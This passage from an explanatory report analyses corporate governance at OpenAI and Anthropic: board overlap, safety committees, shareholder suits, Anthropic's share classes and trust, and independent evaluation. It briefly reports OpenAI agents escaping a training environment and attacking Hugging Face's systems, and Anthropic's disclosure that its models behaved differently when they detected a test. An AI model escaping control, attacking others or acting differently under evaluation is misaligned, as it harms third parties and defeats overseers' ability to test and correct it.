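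These powers are only useful if the foundation's directors are willing to use them against the company, and most of them also sit on the company's board. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts professor who studies accountability in organizations with a social mission, asked in the Tufts Now interview how a board can oversee itself. At the time, all but one of the foundation's directors held both seats. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The directors who dismissed Altman did try to assert control, but they failed.

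The attorneys general had seen the problem. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), they gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board, one of whom had to chair the safety committee. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, already met the requirement. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the deal, calls this the bare minimum. Two of the foundation's eleven directors are now independent of the company's board. If a decision needs a majority, they must persuade at least four of the other nine.

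The overlap between the boards matters less for safety than for other decisions. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide about safety, so someone who sits on both boards has the same legal duty on each. On matters such as lobbying, pay or supplier contracts, the duties differ because the company's directors may also consider profit. Even where the law requires directors to put the mission first, profit can still tempt them. Ellen Aprill, one of the law professors who warned in 2024 that OpenAI's structure depended on its directors, thinks the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

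The safety committee also depends on the company for much of what it knows. An internal group assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain therefore urged OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out part of the committee's authority.

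### When shareholders can sue

Outside safety and security, OpenAI's directors have the ordinary duty of directors of a public benefit corporation. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. It doesn't set how much weight each should get. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A board that explains its reasons will seldom fail that test.

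The members of the public whom the company promises to benefit cannot sue over the balance. Only shareholders can, and section 367 requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares when they file the case. If the company is listed, owning shares worth at least $2 million is also enough.

For a large company, listing makes an enormous difference. Take one worth $500 billion, which is the value implied by the foundation's stake at the time of the restructuring, and assume that all its shares are worth the same:

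- If the company is unlisted, the plaintiffs need 2% of $500 billion, which is $10 billion. Only a few very large investors could meet this requirement.
- If it is listed, they need $2 million, or 0.0004% of the company. Two hundred people with $10,000 each could bring the case together.

If OpenAI lists its shares, the shareholding needed to sue falls by a factor of 5,000. A campaign group that wants to defend the mission could then buy $2 million of shares in order to sue. This comes closer to Tallarita's second remedy than anything available against an unlisted PBC. But the plaintiffs would still face the lenient test, and shareholders who think the board gives profit too little weight could sue under the same rule. Those suits might be more common, since most people who buy shares want them to rise.

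### How the new structure fares on Tallarita's tests

Tallarita does not appear to have published an assessment of the restructuring. He discussed AI governance on a Lawfare podcast in November 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier 2026), but the episode was about Anthropic's stock market listing. Any conclusion about the restructuring drawn from his 2024 tests is therefore an inference, not his own verdict.

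OpenAI discloses more than it used to, but still far less than a listed company. The annual report on its mission is new, but OpenAI has not fully disclosed the terms on which the foundation would receive its extra shares. Musk's trial revealed more than the conditions did. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, court documents showed that Altman had personal stakes worth over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the settlement. Tallarita wanted AI companies to disclose such dealings with insiders without a lawsuit. A stock market listing would force OpenAI to disclose much of this.

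The attorneys general are better placed to enforce the mission than they were when Tallarita assessed them in 2024. They now have regular meetings and advance notice, so they no longer have to find problems by themselves. They also seem willing to act. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by September California's attorney general was investigating. But the attorneys general still gain nothing directly from enforcing the mission, and they have many other cases.

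Musk came closer to Madison's idea. He had the money to sue and a competing company that stood to gain if he won, and his case brought useful facts to light even though he lost. But a competitor has a reason to attack OpenAI whether or not it has broken its promises. Tallarita's remedy requires someone who gains from challenging OpenAI only when it has strayed from its mission, and the restructuring did not give anyone that incentive.

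The new structure's main strength is that its conditions will also bind whoever runs OpenAI next. The mission itself is less secure. Ebrahim points out that it used to commit OpenAI to AI that "safely benefits humanity", and that the current version leaves out "safely". He says this makes the mission meaningless. That seems too strong, because the attorneys general also made the company adopt OpenAI's older charter, which lists long-term safety among its principles. But the change does matter, because directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, and a mission that no longer mentions safety gives them less guidance. In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, writing this promise into the company's certificate of incorporation would have made it legally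 binding, but OpenAI did not do so.

### A safety committee required by law

OpenAI accepted its safety committee as part of a settlement, and the attorneys general had that leverage only because OpenAI began as a charity. Other AI companies never needed their permission. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, would change state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. They wrote before the restructuring and thought OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit and a business had failed. They cited the safety researchers who resigned in 2024 because they felt the company had ignored their concerns.

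Fan and Nguyen model their proposed safety committee on the audit committee that oversees a listed company's accounts. It would have three members, all independent directors with expertise in AI safety. It would recommend a system of safety rules to the full board, require regular audits, and hold management accountable for the results. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost startups money they need to build models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

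A legal requirement would address one of Tallarita's worries, because investors could not avoid it by moving their money to a less careful competitor. Enough states would have to adopt it, though, since a company can choose where to incorporate. The committee would also be weaker than the one OpenAI already has, because it would make recommendations to a board that investors may control, and the proposal does not mention a power to halt a release. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of candidates, which would give funders some influence over who supervises the companies they fund.

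Gadinis would rely more on the courts. He wants companies to set safety policies through a documented process, make named executives responsible for them, and report on compliance to an independent board committee. Judges would then ask whether the board had taken this work seriously, much as they do when a board sells the company. They would not have to decide how safe an AI model is. But under Delaware's current rules for public benefit corporations, only a shareholder can bring such a case.

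## Can Anthropic's trust protect its safety mission on the stock market?

No charity ever controlled Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, so its founders could choose who would supervise the board. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 as a for-profit business, and it is now a public benefit corporation. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. The trust was still in place when Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

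### The trust's original design

Anthropic explained its reasoning in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public can't, and Anthropic thought AI might do the public great harm. Like Bebchuk and Tallarita, it saw that directors of a public benefit corporation still answer only to shareholders, so it created a new kind of shareholder.

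*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust with the company, describes how it was meant to work. The trust holds special Class T shares that let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, but the company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

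Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, who were then to choose their own successors after consulting the company. Trustees serve one-year terms so that the others regularly reconsider each appointment. Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme risks, for example by making sure the company's leaders had reason to test a dangerous model carefully instead of rushing to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in everyday business.

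Because the trust was an experiment, its designers included several ways to change it. The trustees could agree on changes with the shareholders or, until the trustees could elect a majority of directors, with the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust became more powerful, but did not give a figure. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

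### Who votes after the listing

The founders also wanted to keep control, although they owned little of the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Supervoting shares carry more votes than ordinary ones, so founders can keep control with a small stake. Anthropic took this to an extreme, with a single share that outvotes all the ordinary shares combined.

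Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock. The table also draws on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
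| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders fill the other three through their share. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote that share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees' influence should grow as founders leave.

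Each founder also holds about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies that each founder owns roughly 1.4% and the seven together own about 10%. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but doing so will not reduce the votes attached to the Class F share.

These arrangements remove much of the pressure that Bebchuk and Tallarita described in 2020, because outside investors cannot replace the directors and a hostile bidder cannot buy control. But in 2023 Tallarita wanted AI companies to limit the power of executives as well as investors, and the founders' share increases executives' power. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair, are two of the seven people who control that share, and the trust is the main check on them inside the company.

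Unequal voting rights are common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that founders' control doesn't have to cost investors money, but it doesn't show whether founders keep promises to the public.

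### Founders and employees against the trustees

Tallarita and Frazier discussed the filing on the Lawfare podcast on November 10, along with what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Later that month, Tallarita told NPR that if the trustees and the company's leaders disagreed about delaying an advanced model for more tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

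NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the filing closely, reaches a conclusion similar to Tallarita's. He writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' role probably comes from their Class E shares. If the founders' 50.1% counted in the shareholder vote, they would not need anyone else's support.

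The trust cannot be ended unless all seven founders agree. This is a real protection, because any one founder can save the trust and outside investors cannot end it by themselves. But Anthropic's employees may be in a stronger position than OpenAI's were in 2023, when OpenAI's staff had no vote and had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and might also have a formal say.

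Anthropic's employees also have a lot of money at stake. NPR reports that the 5,300 of them hold an estimated $232 billion combined, an average of about $44 million each, or about $17 million if the total includes the founders' stakes. Some employees joined because they care about safety, and wealth may make it easier for them to put principle first. But a long delay to an important model could cost them more than most people earn in a lifetime.

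### Who can stop a release

The trustees choose directors, but there is no sign that they can stop a model's release themselves. Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus is unclear about who has the final say, and Frazier told him he had seen no explicit rule leaving the decision to the board. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the board to make the most important decisions about AI. If the trustees thought a release the board had allowed was unsafe, they could replace their four directors and hope the new ones would overrule the executives. That could take too long if the company planned to release the model within days. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release.

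The trustees also need to know enough to recognize a dangerous decision. Only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher in that group, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty when Anthropic filed its S-1.

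To Mowshowitz, the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Tallarita's 2023 advice is a partial defense of the trust, because he worried that a board full of AI experts would see risks too much as developers do. The current trustees should have the distance from developers that he wanted, but they still need someone independent to explain the technical evidence to them, especially if the company's own experts disagree.

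### Pressure from the share price

Investors can affect a company without votes. Tallarita told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that are "bad for the bottom line, the stock price will react", giving investors a reason to pressure the company. A lower price reduces the wealth of founders and employees. It also means the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money.

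Anthropic may need that money. The public offering raised $81.3 billion and a separate private sale raised another $26 billion, but Mowshowitz estimates from the filing that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. It will have to pay for this from revenue or new financing. Needing new financing is the kind of dependence on investors that Tallarita described in 2023.

Amodei rejected this concern on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that the money strengthened its position. He has a point, because a company with plenty of cash can afford to delay a product, at least for a while. The law also gives directors discretion to delay, as a Delaware court confirmed in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*.

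Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) points out in *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic’s IPO puts AI accountability to the test* that Anthropic's biggest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which want a reliable product. Anthropic could therefore lose sales after a careless release. This gives it good reason to prevent failures that hurt its customers, but less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers, which is the harm Anthropic created the trust to deal with.

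### When guardians do too much

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter worry about the trustees as well as the investors. They use the term "agents without principals" for guardians who can override investors for the sake of a mission and answer to no one else. Because benefit to humanity is harder to measure than profit, a company cannot design pay that rewards these guardians for doing their job well. Fried and Reiter argue that without such incentives, guardians may act recklessly or give in to investors.

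Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors chose their own successors and for about twenty years settled their disagreements with Unilever privately. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week after the directors' 2021 announcement about the Israeli license, and more than a fifth over six months. A company that large can lose value over six months for many other reasons, so the dispute may not explain the whole fall. But the directors clearly failed by their own standard, because the sales they had tried to end became permanent.

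Fried and Reiter call harm to both investors and the mission "double trouble", and think OpenAI's directors caused it too. They are more optimistic about Anthropic because of the failsafe, which they call a "kill switch". When they wrote in May 2026, they understood that it let a supermajority of investors remove the trustees. Fried told Gioino that he expected trustees to back off if investors strongly objected to their plans. But he and Reiter acknowledge that trustees who fear removal may do too little for safety.

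The rule NPR described in November changes that analysis. If investors now need the consent of all seven founders, they cannot use the kill switch as Fried and Reiter expected. This makes the trust harder for investors to defeat, but also gives them less protection against a reckless trustee. The decision depends instead on the founders, each of whom has more than $20 billion in Anthropic shares.

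The trust's four directors could outvote the other three to dismiss Amodei over a safety dispute, unless this is one of the board decisions that Gioino reports need a supermajority. Employees could then threaten to follow him to a competitor, as OpenAI's did. If the other founders took his side, they could also ask shareholders to dissolve the trust. If the directors lost, Tallarita could reasonably see another defeat for formal control, while Fried and Reiter might see another board that had damaged its own cause. Both readings could be right, because directors are more likely to lose such a fight if they start it carelessly.

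There is little evidence for either view. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and at Ben & Jerry's the arrangement worked for two decades before it failed. Fried says Anthropic's version would need to last 10 or 15 years before others might copy it. Like Tallarita, he and Reiter doubt that one careful company can achieve much while its competitors remain free to act.

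### Does anyone gain by enforcing safety?

The listing can also be judged by the two remedies Tallarita proposed in 2024, although the judgment here is not his own. The first was to disclose as much as listed companies do, which Anthropic now has to do. The S-1 even included unflattering information about safety. As Gadinis notes, Anthropic warned that its models had behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring did not cover every use of them.

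The second remedy was to give outsiders the legal power to enforce the mission and a strong incentive to use it. The listing provides some of that power, because the $2 million threshold for a lawsuit now applies to Anthropic's shareholders. But these shareholders gain nothing extra if the company becomes safer for people outside it.

Short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall, can make money by exposing a safety failure that the company has hidden. Shareholders who lose money may sue if the company misled them, and their lawyers can earn a share of the settlement. These incentives come closer to Tallarita's idea of setting one ambition against another than anything Anthropic faced as a private company. But they reward people for catching false statements, not for preventing danger. If Anthropic openly warned of a risk and released the model anyway, shareholders would have little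 to sue over. Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that its safeguards may prove inadequate.

Anthropic's trustees can act for the public, but their only rewards for doing it well are their colleagues' respect and their own satisfaction. Having no financial stake makes them harder to tempt, but it does not make them more vigilant.

### An independent evaluator

Gadinis thinks Anthropic needs better monitoring. He credits the company with writing influential safety rules and explaining how it applies them, including when it withheld its Mythos model from general release. But he says companies tend to hide their failures, citing Enron and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where insiders knew of the problems well before outsiders did. Anthropic may also lose sight of how its own processes work, because Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis therefore argues for independent evaluation, and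 says Anthropic is already working to develop an evaluator.

Such an evaluator could give the trustees the technical knowledge they lack and help directors and shareholders tell whether the company was keeping its promises. But Enron also had a well-paid outside auditor, so the evaluator's value would depend heavily on who hires it and whether it can publish its findings. Anthropic could let the trustees choose the evaluator and receive its reports directly, since they have no financial stake in the findings.
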